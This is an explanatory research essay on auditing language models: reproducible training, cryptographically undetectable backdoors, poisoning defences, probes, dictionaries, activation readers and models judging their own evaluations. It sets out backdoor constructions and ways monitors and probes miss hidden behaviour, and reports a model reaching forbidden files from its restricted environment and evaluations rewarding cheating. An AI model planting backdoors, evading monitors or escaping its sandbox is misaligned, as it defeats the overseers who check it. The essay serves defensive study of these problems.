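On one machine this is fairly easy. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, explain that most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode for this purpose. On different hardware the results usually differ, because computers round nearly every number they calculate, and the order of the calculations affects the rounding. Here is an example with three significant digits:

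```
(100 + 0.4) + 0.4  =  100 + 0.4  =  100
100 + (0.4 + 0.4)  =  100 + 0.8  =  101
```

Training consists largely of long sums. A graphics processor, or GPU, splits each sum among thousands of parallel lanes and combines the parts in a pattern that depends on the hardware, while an ordinary processor may add the numbers one after another. *Verde* (2025) notes that even on a single device, storing a table of numbers differently in memory can change the order of addition.

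There are other causes. Some chips multiply two numbers and add a third in one instruction, rounding once, while others round after each operation. Apple's GPUs treat extremely small numbers as zero, and NVIDIA's by default don't. Different chips also produce different random numbers from the same seed, and changing the number of machines can change the order of the training data.

Each difference is tiny, but every training step starts from the previous one's result, so two faithful runs end with different weights. A tester could accept weights that are merely close, but Donaghy and colleagues object that a few data points can install a backdoor, so checks that only establish a probable match could miss it.

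### An auditable training run and its cost

Donaghy and colleagues at the company Gensyn removed these differences by fixing every choice in advance. Their software library, RepOps, adds numbers in the same order on every kind of chip. Where chips handle very small numbers differently, it makes them all behave like the least capable one. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how the machines divide the work. The training data also form one fixed sequence, however many machines there are.

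They used this method to train Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion weights. It took 29.5 days on six machines with eight GPUs each. They also measured the speed of the same design in PyTorch, the standard software, on the same six machines:

| Training method | Tokens per second | Slowdown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PyTorch, 16-bit numbers | 1,136,000 | none |
| Reproducible, 8-bit numbers | 217,500 | 5.2 times |
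| Reproducible, 8-bit numbers, with a hash of the model at every step | 169,400 | 6.7 times |
| Reproducible, 16-bit numbers | 129,100 | 8.8 times |

Open-1B used the third method. Donaghy and colleagues say it needs about five times the computing resources of PyTorch, but the ratio is higher in a like-for-like comparison where both use 16-bit numbers. Partly for this reason, they trained the model on about a tenth as much text as a comparable open model, and it scores worse on standard tests.

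An auditor can check one step without repeating the whole run. Gensyn published the data, a copy of the weights from every hundredth step and a hash for each step. The auditor's computer recomputes the step, doing the job of each GPU in turn, and checks that the result matches the published hash. Many auditors are meant to cover the run between them.

Auditors do need to cover every training step. If they checked a random tenth of the steps after Gensyn had published the hashes, a developer who had altered the weights at just one step would escape detection nine times in ten, because every other step would follow correctly from the one before.

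Auditors also share RepOps, which Donaghy and colleagues describe as proprietary. If its common code contained a fault or a hidden payload, it would affect the original run and every replay, and the hashes would still match. Malka and colleagues demonstrated the same weakness in reproducible builds. The remedy would be a second, independently written library that follows the same rules for rounding and the order of operations.

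Work on imitating GPUs may make that easier. In *Hawkeye*, Badash, Boneh and colleagues (2026) used tests to work out how several generations of NVIDIA GPUs round and add during matrix multiplication, the main operation in training. An ordinary processor can then repeat those multiplications exactly. This moves most of the extra work from the developer to the auditor, who can check a sample. But the auditor would also have to reproduce the other operations in a training step.

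The computing overhead of reproducible training is also falling. *CertiSum* (2026) describes a method for training with four-bit numbers that gives identical results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, and when the work is divided differently. The method identifies sums that are exact in any order and uses special routines for the rest. It is often faster than ordinary 16-bit training, though some of that speed comes from using smaller numbers.

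Checking a model in use takes even less computation. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a verifier can reproduce an NVIDIA system's outputs exactly without slowing the system down, if it avoids one class of operations, whose order can vary between runs. The operator has to record the type of GPU, the exact weights and how the machines divided the work. This check can confirm that an answer came from particular weights, which helps detect a secretly substituted model, but it can't show how those weights were produced.

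### What matching weights establish

A match after retraining means the weights follow from the data, the code and the seed. It rules out undisclosed training data and secret edits to the weights. But it establishes less than a match in DDC, because training data don't specify how the model should behave.

Donaghy and colleagues accept that an audit doesn't remove biases from a model, but say it lets an auditor be "absolutely certain which biases may be present". That goes too far, since the auditor knows only which text the model learned from. If an attacker had slipped a few harmful documents into the published data, every step of the audit would still pass.

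Somebody would have to find those documents in Open-1B's training text, which is roughly 400 billion tokens long. One person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need more than 2,000 years to read it all. A language model could read it much faster, but the auditor would then have to trust that model's judgement too.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

An attacker can also plant a backdoor without altering the data or the code. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company delivers an accurate classifier but keeps a secret key. With the key, it can reverse the decision on any application by changing the application slightly, for example in the last digits of the amount.

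They define such a backdoor by comparison with an honest training method. The backdoored method produces a classifier and a key, and anyone with the key can flip the classifier's answer by changing an input slightly. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient algorithm can tell classifiers made by the two methods apart. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in *n*, a number that sets the level of security. It fails to tell the classifiers apart if its chance of flagging one is almost the same for both methods, with a difference that shrinks faster than 1/*n*, 1/*n*² or 1 over any higher power of *n* as *n* grows.

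There are two main theorems, which make different promises:

| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest training methods covered | Any | Random Fourier Features |
| Undetectable to | Efficient algorithms that can only query the classifier | Efficient algorithms that also see all its weights |
| Assumption | Strongly unforgeable digital signatures exist | At least one of two lattice problems is hard for quantum computers |
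| Can an observer of triggered inputs make new ones? | No | Yes, after one example |

The signature backdoor uses digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The attacker adds a signature checker to a finished model. If part of the input is a valid signature of the rest, the checker outputs whatever answer the attacker has encoded in the input. Otherwise the original model answers. No feasible amount of testing without the key will trigger the backdoor. The signatures it needs exist if there are any one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on those. Goldwasser and colleagues don't try to hide the checker, so someone who examines the weights may still notice it.

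Further training might not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues show that an attacker can combine three copies of a network by majority vote. Changing any single weight then affects at most one vote and never the answer, so the usual training method has no direction in which to move the weights and leaves them unchanged.

The random-feature backdoor withstands inspection of the weights, but applies to a much narrower kind of network. Random Fourier Features is a method with one hidden layer, whose weights are random and stay fixed. Training sets only the final layer, which adds up the hidden layer's outputs and answers yes or no according to the sign of the total. Each hidden output is a cosine, where *x* is the input, *g* a list of random weights, *b* a random shift, and ⟨*g*, *x*⟩ the sum of the products of their entries:

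```
honest:      g comes from a normal distribution
backdoored:  g comes from a distribution that looks normal,
             but ⟨g, key⟩ is always very close to a whole number plus ½

cos(2π(⟨g, x + key⟩ + b)) = cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b) + 2π⟨g, key⟩)
                          ≈ −cos(2π(⟨g, x⟩ + b))
```

If ⟨*g*, key⟩ is 3.5, for example, adding the key shifts the cosine by seven half-turns, which reverses its sign. This happens to every hidden output, so the total changes sign and the decision flips. The theorem holds only if the trained final layer keeps the total from falling too close to zero. The key can be sparse. For inputs of *d* numbers, it changes at most *d*^(1/*c*) of them, where *c* is any fixed whole number. With a million numbers and *c* = 3, it changes at most 100.

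The attacker here follows the prescribed training method on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who repeated the run with the same random numbers would get exactly the same weights, including the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues therefore note that proving the training ran correctly is not enough. The client must also supply the random numbers, or the trainer must prove they were fairly drawn, or several servers, at least one of them honest, must generate them together. Open-1B's method of calculating random numbers should also make this attack much harder, because a developer can choose the seed but not each number separately.

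### Why more detectors do not help

Suppose an auditor has twenty efficient detectors, built by different people on different principles. A program that runs all twenty and raises the alarm if any of them does is also an efficient algorithm, so the random-feature theorem covers it. It would raise the alarm almost exactly as often for honest classifiers as for backdoored ones. The same is true of any other way of combining the results, and of tools trained on activations, because anyone with the weights can compute the activations. Independence between detectors therefore gains the auditor nothing where the theorem applies, whereas in DDC one clean compiler is enough to expose the attack.

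The theorem covers only one kind of classifier whose hidden weights never change, whereas developers of language models train all the layers. Goldwasser and colleagues call the construction a proof of concept, and leave open whether such a backdoor could survive further training. They outline a similar construction, under a different assumption, for another simple network with a single hidden layer and a different activation function. If the assumptions hold, these results show that no general method can be guaranteed to find every backdoor in every network, but they don't show that backdoors in today's language models are undetectable.

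The assumption behind the random-feature backdoor concerns two problems about arbitrary lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. One is to decide whether a lattice's shortest vector is below a given length or longer by at least a certain factor. The other is to find a full set of independent vectors that are nearly as short as possible. In November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for certain structured lattices. Ryan's *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026) explains that the algorithm exploits an algebraic structure that generic lattices lack. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, reports that Anthropic found no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, and that its other findings strengthen the theoretical basis for their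 security.

### Retraining to recover a trigger

Poisoned training data offer less protection to an attacker. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that reach a model only through the labels on its training examples, which indicate whether the model should misbehave on each input. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and get a model that recognises it about equally well. Making the trigger too hard for the defender to learn would also prevent the attacker from installing it.

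Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. When the trigger depended on a single secret position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together. When it depended on a secret that was computationally hard to learn, neither the attacker nor the defender did better than chance.

Careful control of training helps because it can close the routes that Goldwasser and colleagues used, through random numbers and direct changes to the weights. But it doesn't reduce every remaining attack to Kaneko's case, since an attacker might also craft the training inputs to suit a secret key. Kaneko explicitly distinguishes reconstructing a trigger from detecting that a backdoor exists. The defender also needs examples of inputs that do and don't set off the backdoor, and an auditor whose model has never misbehaved has no triggered examples.

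### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A user may be able to disable a backdoor without knowing whether there is one. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest running the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averaging the answers. If the noise is much larger than the change an attacker makes to the input to trigger the backdoor, that change makes almost no difference to the average. This works however the attacker built the model, as long as the correct answers vary smoothly from one input to the next. But the user has to know roughly how large the attacker's change could be. An attacker who knows the amount of noise can prepare a backdoor that needs a larger change, and adding enough noise to defeat that backdoor may make the model useless.

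Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, developed this approach further, with methods that provably weaken or remove some backdoors using only the model's answers. They took inspiration from random self-reducibility, a property of problems in which the answer for any input can be worked out from the answers for random ones. A simple case is a function *f* for which *f*(*x* + *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*), with all the arithmetic done modulo a prime number:

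```
wanted:             f(x), where x may contain a trigger
choose at random:   r
ask the model for:  f(x + r) and f(r)
answer:             f(x + r) − f(r)
```

*x* + *r* and *r* are each completely random on its own, so the trigger in *x* never reaches the model in a recognisable form. If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, the answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, and taking the majority of three attempts reduces this to about 0.1%. The attempts fail independently, even though they all use the same untrusted model, because the user chooses a new *r* each time, after the attacker has finished.

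The defence depends on the structure of the correct answers, which the attacker can't change. A user can rely on it for a function like *f*, but nobody knows how to split an ordinary question to a language model into random questions whose answers add up to the answer the user wants.

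## How dictionaries and probes depend on the model they inspect

Retraining can confirm where a network's weights came from, but not how the network will respond to an untried input. Auditors who want to know more look at activations, usually with a dictionary or probe trained for that model. Such a tool can depend on the model for its data, parameters and authorship. The data always come from the model, because the tool learns only from activations the model produced on text somebody chose. The parameters come from the model if the tool starts as a copy of its weights, but dictionaries and probes rarely copy any. Authorship depends on the model if it, or a closely related model, writes the tool's code, labels its output or judges the results. The extent of this last dependence varies, and at Anthropic it is now considerable.

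### Training a dictionary

A dictionary, or sparse autoencoder, has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns an activation *x*, which is a list of *d* numbers, into a longer list of *m* strengths, most of which should be zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by a learned direction and adds up the results to get an approximation of *x*, here called *y*:

```
encoder:   f = max(0, W x + b)                      m strengths
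decoder:   y = f1·D1 + f2·D2 + ... + fm·Dm + c      D1 to Dm are directions
loss:      |x − y|² + λ (f1 + f2 + ... + fm)
```

Training adjusts *W*, *b*, *c* and the directions to minimise the average loss. The first term measures how badly the dictionary reconstructs the activation. The second is a penalty, weighted by λ, that favours using few directions. Every direction has length 1, because longer directions would allow smaller strengths and so a smaller penalty.

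Here is a toy dictionary for activations of two numbers. Its three directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), λ is 0.1, and the activation is (3, 4):

```
f1 = max(0,  1.00×3 − 1.00×4)          = 0
f2 = max(0, −1.50×3 + 1.00×4)          = 0
f3 = max(0,  0.75×3 + 1.00×4 − 1.25)   = 5

y    = 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4)
loss = 0 + 0.1×5      = 0.5
```

The first two directions could have reconstructed this activation just as well, with strengths of 3 and 4, but the loss would have been 0.7. So the loss favours the single direction. (It is slightly lower still if the strength is 4.95, because the smaller penalty outweighs the small error.)

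Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something recognisable, such as a language or a topic. Training doesn't label the directions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that a person or another model has to infer each direction's meaning from the examples on which it is strongest, and that this is sometimes difficult.

### Fitting a probe

A linear probe is much smaller than a dictionary and needs labels. To build a lie detector, for example, researchers collect activations from cases where they know whether the model was lying, then fit a direction *w* and a threshold *t*. The probe flags a new activation *x* if *w*·*x*, the sum of the products of their corresponding entries, is greater than *t*. Researchers often fit *w* by logistic regression, which makes the labels as probable as possible. A simpler method sets *w* to the average dishonest activation minus the average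 honest one, and *t* to the value of *w*·*x* at the midpoint between the two averages.

In the next example, the first number in each activation reflects whether the model is lying and the second whether it is playing a role. The researchers obtained their lies by asking the model to play dishonest characters:

```
lying, in a role:       (2, 3)  (2, 5)       average (2, 4)
honest, no role:        (0, 1)  (0, −1)      average (0, 0)

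w = (2, 4)              t = 2×1 + 4×2 = 10

training examples       score 16, 24, 4, −4    all correct
a lie, no role          (2, 0) scores 4        missed
honest, in a role       (0, 4) scores 16       flagged
```

The probe classifies every training example correctly, although it relies more on signs of role-playing than on signs of lying. More examples of the same kind would not expose the problem. Honest statements made while playing a role would, but the researchers have to think of including them.

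Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a similar limit on readers that learn from questions with known answers. Researchers can train these readers only where they can find out what an activation contains, so the training data are narrow and the readers must generalise more. A probe for lying has the same limit, and the lies that matter most to an auditor are probably the hardest to collect.

### What the data leave out

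A dictionary needs no labels, so researchers can train it on far more text, but a hidden behaviour with a rare trigger may still never appear. Even if it does appear a few times, training has little reason to give it a direction. Suppose the behaviour adds a component of strength *a* to a fraction *p* of the training activations, at right angles to everything the dictionary already represents. Without a direction for it, the squared error is *a*² each time. With one, the best strength is *a* − λ/2, and the average saving works out as follows:

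```
saving = p × (a − λ/2)²                                        with λ = 0.1

strength 5, in one activation per million:    0.0000245
strength 1, in one activation per thousand:   0.0009025
```

The weak but common component saves about 37 times as much as the strong but rare one, so a dictionary with a limited number of directions will tend to represent the common one. If the trigger never appears, *p* is zero and representing the trigger's component saves nothing.

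The usual measure of quality won't reveal the omission either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score their readers, as researchers score dictionaries, by the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the variance of the activations. Because this measure uses an average, it barely changes when a reader or dictionary misses a component that occurs once in a million activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also note that dictionary features can have "unpredictable coverage gaps". Auditors could train probes to cover these gaps if they could predict them.

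An unfamiliar activation can also produce a confident wrong reading. Suppose that the text used to train the toy dictionary gave rise to only three activations, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (3, 4). The dictionary reconstructs all three exactly. Now a trigger produces (−2, 0):

```
f1 = max(0, −2)             = 0
f2 = max(0,  3)             = 3
f3 = max(0, −1.5 − 1.25)    = 0

y = 3 × (0, 1) = (0, 3)      squared error = 4 + 9 = 13
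```

The second direction gets a strength of 3, although the activation doesn't contain what that direction represents. An auditor who read only the labels would see a familiar topic. The large error would reveal the problem, so it is worth checking the error for individual activations as well as the average. But this helps only if the auditor runs the model on an input that contains the trigger.

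Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are two configurations of one model, contains some evidence that probes work unevenly. It reports tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working. Anthropic uses what it calls prompt injection probes to inspect such material before the model acts on it. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded against two other models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, both running without extended thinking, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers:

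| Task | Opus 5, no probes | Opus 5, with probes | Sonnet 5, no probes | Sonnet 5, with probes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coding, against the stronger of two automated attackers | 84.94% | 17.00% | 40.30% | 37.51% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 3.57% | 3.29% | 4.86% | 1.04% |

With Opus 5, the probes stopped about four-fifths of the otherwise successful attacks in coding and hardly any in computer use. With Sonnet 5, it was the other way round. The computer-use figures come from only 14 scenarios, and an older model probably answered some of the requests sent to Opus 5. The training data may not explain the pattern, since different attacks get past different models. Still, testing the probes on one model in one setting would have given a poor idea of how they performed elsewhere.

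Auditors also choose which activations to inspect. For the same system card, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder to look for differences between what the model was computing and what it wrote. It mostly examined transcripts that its behavioural monitoring had already flagged, and all the activations came from an early snapshot of the model. This is a sensible way to investigate known problems, but it is much less likely to reveal a state that had not yet affected behaviour or one that developed later in training.

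Tests may produce unusual activations. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's figures for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.2. An investigating model with tools for reading activations examined each audit transcript, and a judge rated the evidence that the model internally treated the situation as a test. In 43% of transcripts, the judge connected this to a concrete choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. cheema objects that Anthropic does little to estimate how much such awareness changes the model's behaviour. Awareness of being tested could also mislead a probe. If every lie in the training data comes from a staged test that the model recognises as one, the probe could detect that recognition instead of lying, as with role-playing in the example above.

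### Learning to say what people would believe

Even a probe that copies none of the model's weights relies on them to compute its input. A linear probe for an activation of 4,096 numbers adds 4,097 parameters to the model's billions of weights.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), published by the non-profit Alignment Research Center, examines what can go wrong when people train an addition of this kind. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A network called the predictor receives a camera's view of the vault and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. But some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would look just as good. To predict that video correctly, the predictor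 must in some sense have predicted the tampering too.

People could therefore try to read the answer from the predictor's internal computation. Christiano and colleagues add a second output, the reporter, which shares that computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can train the reporter only on scenes they understand well enough to label, and at least two kinds of reporter would pass that training. A "direct translator" converts the predictor's internal state into an answer. A "human simulator" works out what a person who saw the video and the actions would conclude.

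| Scene | Diamond really there? | Video shows it? | Direct translator | Human simulator |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training: nothing happens | Yes | Yes | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| Training: an obvious theft | No | No | "No" | "No" |
| Later: tampering that nobody can spot | No | Yes | "No" | "Yes" |

The two reporters have the same training loss, so the training data don't favor either. If the labelers mislabel a scene, the human simulator gets a lower loss because it reproduces the mistake.

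One remedy is to collect harder examples. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, then label the scene with what really happened. A reporter that imitates an ordinary observer would now give wrong answers, but Christiano and colleagues describe one that would still pass. If people know of a hundred weaknesses in the camera's software, it checks for all hundred, as a very thorough observer would. It fails only when the system uses a trick that no person would have thought of, so no person can supply training examples of such tricks.

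Another proposal is to reward reporters whose answers depend on the predictor's internal state, because a human simulator can ignore everything except the video and the actions. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample. The reporter could use the internal state as a random seed to choose among the situations a person would consider possible after watching the video. Its answers would then vary with the internal state without revealing anything about it.

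These are arguments about the worst case. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible situation in which it fails, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter ordinary training would produce. They think installing many independent cameras that watch one another is a good precaution, but they don't want to rely on it because a sufficiently capable system might defeat all the cameras.

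The problem applies to an ordinary probe for truth. If people label the training statements, "true" and "what people think is true" coincide wherever the labels are right, so the fitted direction may track either. Researchers can partly separate the two by using statements that most people get wrong but an expert can check. This is much the same remedy as the vault operator's, and it doesn't work for statements beyond the experts' knowledge. Training a dictionary avoids the problem because it uses no labels, but the problem returns when somebody names the directions.

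Unlike a trusting-trust attack, a human simulator could arise unintentionally from honest training with correct labels. Repeating the training on another machine would only produce the same reporter.

### Models that work on their own evaluations

Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 disclosed that the model had helped to debug its own evaluations and analyse the results. Anthropic argued that this posed no significant risk because models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous, coherent goals of their own, and because it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6.

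The second reason is partly circular, since some of that evidence presumably came through software the model had helped repair. The first reason does not depend on that software, but it is a judgement about training methods in general. *When the Evaluator Becomes the Evaluated* argues that Anthropic acknowledges the circularity without resolving it, which seems fair. Anthropic also warned that, as models improve, its teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

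*Claude Opus 4.6 System Card Part 1*, a commentary on the same document, makes the broader complaint that most of the card consists of Claude evaluating Claude with little or no human supervision. Anthropic explained why it trusted this arrangement in a separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work. Opus 4.5 and earlier models had conducted or scored the evaluations, so Opus 4.6 did not evaluate itself. Anthropic based its trust mainly on dozens of hours of human review of the evaluating models' output, and partly on Opus 4.5's good behaviour in ordinary use. Human reviewers can notice when a model has scored a transcript wrongly, but they can't notice a behaviour that the investigating model never drew out, because there is no transcript of it.

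The same report describes how Anthropic monitors its employees' use of Claude for programming. For over 90% of these employees, a supervisor based on Opus 4.5 checked at least a tenth of the code changes and commands, and it flagged about 10,000 a week. A filter based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 removed common false alarms, and the same model summarised the rest. A researcher reviewed the summaries and about 20 full transcripts each week. In tests, the supervisor caught 91% of 187 artificial attacks, but Anthropic did not test the filter. If the filter wrongly removed a fifth of the real attacks that the supervisor caught, the supervisor and filter together would catch about 73%, and the researcher would be unlikely to notice the loss.

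By September 2026 Claude models had taken on more of the work. For the Mythos 5.1 assessment, Anthropic ran about 4,100 investigations of each model it compared. Claude Mythos 5, the predecessor of Mythos 5.1, and a variant of Mythos 5 trained without safeguards conducted the investigations, and Mythos 5 also judged the results. When Anthropic used the natural language autoencoder, a Claude model ran the investigation, Claude grouped the findings, and people reviewed the groups. In all, human experts read hundreds of the tens of thousands of transcripts.

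Mythos 5 then reviewed a nearly final draft of the assessment, with access to many of Anthropic's internal discussions. It called the draft accurate and candid, but objected to some choices about what to include. For example, the draft's list of blind spots left out some gaps that staff had identified. Anthropic agreed with the broad conclusions and published the review. The objections suggest that the review was more than a formality. But Mythos 5 had also acted as the judge for much of the assessment, so a blind spot in the model could have affected both the scores and the review.

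Anthropic measured one kind of bias directly by having models grade transcripts of unacceptable behaviour, sometimes telling them that Claude had written the transcript and sometimes that another company's model had. Mythos 5.1 was more lenient towards supposed Claude transcripts by 0.1 points out of 10, a small effect but the first clear bias of this kind since Opus 4.7. The test can't detect a shared blind spot, because a grader that fails to recognise a fault will miss it whichever model it is told wrote the transcript.

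Using a predecessor as the judge resembles using an old version of the suspect compiler in DDC. The predecessor can't have been affected by anything peculiar to the new model's training, but the two may share older faults. During outside testing, Fable 5.1 submitted code to a compiler outside its restricted environment and so obtained files it should not have been able to read. The testers searched their records and found that Fable 5 had done the same. According to Anthropic, its internal evaluations missed this case and several recent, more serious ones, all of which outside evaluators caught.

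An older model may also be unable to find what a newer one can do. After it began training Mythos 5.1, Anthropic discovered that about half of its computer-use exercises either rewarded cheating or left opportunities for it. It had tested new exercises beforehand with older models, which couldn't find some of the tricks. Anthropic has since found that older models discover more of them when given much more computing time. An old compiler doesn't have this disadvantage in DDC, because it only has to translate one program correctly.

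### How far the comparison with compilers goes

A corrupt compiler produces every instruction of any disassembler it compiles, but a model has no such control over the training of a dictionary. An ordinary optimisation program, which would work equally well on another model's activations, calculates the dictionary's weights, and the model supplies only the activations. The dictionary will therefore miss something only if untampered training on those activations fails to capture it.

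A rare trigger can cause such a gap by accident, as the calculation of savings showed. Causing one on purpose would be harder, because researchers usually train the dictionary after the model is finished, so the model's training did not reward evading it. Developers weaken this protection if they use an inspection tool's results to train the model, since models trained against a known probe can learn to evade it.

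The comparison with compilers becomes closer when the model writes or repairs the software that collects the activations and trains the dictionary, because its work is then part of the inspecting tool. But people can read the source code the model writes, whereas Thompson's backdoor survived because it existed only in an executable. Readable code is no safeguard if reviewers approve changes they don't understand, as Anthropic fears they may.

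A second training program, written by people or by another company's model, would provide a check similar to DDC. Given the same activations and the same rules for rounding and random numbers, both programs should produce identical dictionaries. Training a dictionary takes far less computation than training a language model, so this should be practical. A match would show that neither program had tampered with the training, unless both had done so in the same way. Somebody would still have to choose the text, collect the activations honestly and name the directions, and comparing the dictionaries would not check those steps.

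## Readers made from a copy of the audited model

A reader puts activations into words itself, whereas someone has to name a dictionary's directions. If the reader starts as a copy of the audited model, it depends on that model for its parameters as well as its data. There is good reason to start from a copy, because in earlier work cited by *Activation Oracles*, models explained their own internal computations better than a different model could.

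### Activation oracles

An activation oracle's prompt contains the number of the layer that the activations came from, a row of placeholder tokens and a question, such as whether the text expresses a positive sentiment. At each placeholder, the software adds one of the audited model's activations to the oracle's own activation, after rescaling it to the same length. If *h* is the oracle's activation and *v* the audited model's, with |*h*| and |*v*| for their lengths:

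```
new activation = h + |h| × v/|v|

h = (3, 4)     has length 5
v = (0, 2)     becomes (0, 5)
result         (3, 9)
```

This happens near the start of the oracle, so its remaining layers can process the added material much as they process words.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples. Some were questions about the audited model's hidden instructions, such as an order to act like a pirate. Others were yes-or-no questions about a text, and the rest required the oracle to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after the activations. Training changed only a LoRA addition and took ten hours on one GPU for Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba with about 8 billion weights.

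The researchers then tested the oracles on models with secrets. In the game Taboo, a model gives clues to a secret word without saying it. The oracle identified the word 21% of the time from activations recorded while somebody was trying to extract it, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of looking inside the model. In all these tests, the oracle had been trained on the original model, before that model was taught a secret. Later experiments suggest that this was an advantage, although Karvonen and colleagues present it as a handicap that their oracles overcame.

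Activation oracles usually give an answer even when they have little basis for it, because nothing in their training teaches them to express uncertainty. Anthropic's summary of the work describes a subtler problem. A model may represent several facts about a user without inferring that the user is Irish, and an oracle might make that inference itself and report it as the model's. This is a milder version of the human simulator's fault in *Eliciting latent knowledge*.

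### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder needs no questions and no labelled answers. It consists of a verbaliser, which turns an activation into a description of a few hundred words at most, and a reconstructor, which turns the description back into an activation:

```
h      an activation from one chosen layer, scaled to length 1
z      the verbaliser's description of h
R(z)   the reconstructor's attempt to recover h from z

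loss = average of |h − R(z)|²
```

The reconstructor's copy of the audited model keeps only the layers up to the one that *h* came from, and it learns in the usual way. The verbaliser outputs text, which the error can't flow back through, so it is trained with reinforcement learning. It writes several descriptions of each activation and becomes more likely to write the kind that the reconstructor decodes best. A penalty discourages it from drifting into unreadable text.

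Plain copies of the audited model produced nonsense, because a language model is not trained to take its own middle-layer activations as input in place of a word. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues solved this with a warm start. They gave another model, Claude Opus 4.5, short pieces of text and asked it to list the four or five features that a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each piece. They then fine-tuned the verbaliser to write these summaries from the corresponding activations, and the reconstructor to do the reverse. They acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

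After the warm start, the autoencoder explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations. Reinforcement learning raised this to between 0.6 and 0.8, which left at least a fifth of the variance unexplained.

Researchers call the invented details in the descriptions confabulations. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. False claims about the text were common, and further training didn't change their frequency much. Claims about broad themes were right more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were right more often than those that didn't. Deleting a true claim from a description usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. All these checks tested claims about the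 text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

Two copies of one model might also develop a private code in which harmless-looking sentences carry information that only the reconstructor can use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, which is good evidence that most of the information was in the plain meaning of the descriptions.

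### An oracle for a model that already has a secret

An auditor who suspects a finished model of hiding a secret can train a reader from a version that predates the secret only if somebody kept one. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva tested what happens when the reader is trained from a model that already has the secret. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to play Taboo with one of five secret words: leaf, moon, wave, flag or book. Cooperative copies gave clues without saying the word, while strict ones also learned to refuse attempts to extract it. For each word and style, they trained one copy only on the game and another on an equal mixture of the game and ordinary conversation, for 20 models in all.

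They trained oracles on activations from these subjects, and a base oracle on activations from the original Qwen3-8B. The next table covers cooperative subjects trained only on the game. It gives the share of attempts in which an oracle named the exact word, averaged over the five words. An "own" oracle was trained on a subject with the same word as the subject under test, and an "other-word" oracle on a subject with a different word.

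| What the subject was doing | Base oracle | Other-word oracles | Own oracle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Giving a clue | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Answering a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Thinking of the word silently | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Repeating a fixed, neutral reply | 68% | 4% | under 1% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Bersia and Gaintseva present the first row's figures as averages over all five situations, but their detailed results show that the figures apply only to clues.

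Each oracle did worst on the word of the subject it trained on, though one might expect it to specialize in that subject. This was only partly because training on secretive models made the oracles worse in general. The other-word oracles fell well behind the base oracle, and almost failed when the subject's reply gave nothing away. Clean readers can fail too. As the last row shows, even the base oracle never found the secret when it was not in use.

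A subject with two secrets separated the effects more clearly. Bersia and Gaintseva trained one on both leaf and moon, then measured the average probability that each oracle gave to each word while the subject was giving clues:

| Oracle | Probability of "leaf" | Probability of "moon" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 6.0% | 32.0% |
| Trained on the leaf subject | 1.1% | 23.9% |
| Trained on the moon subject | 6.9% | 14.3% |

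Both oracles received exactly the same activations, and each was weak on the word from its own training.

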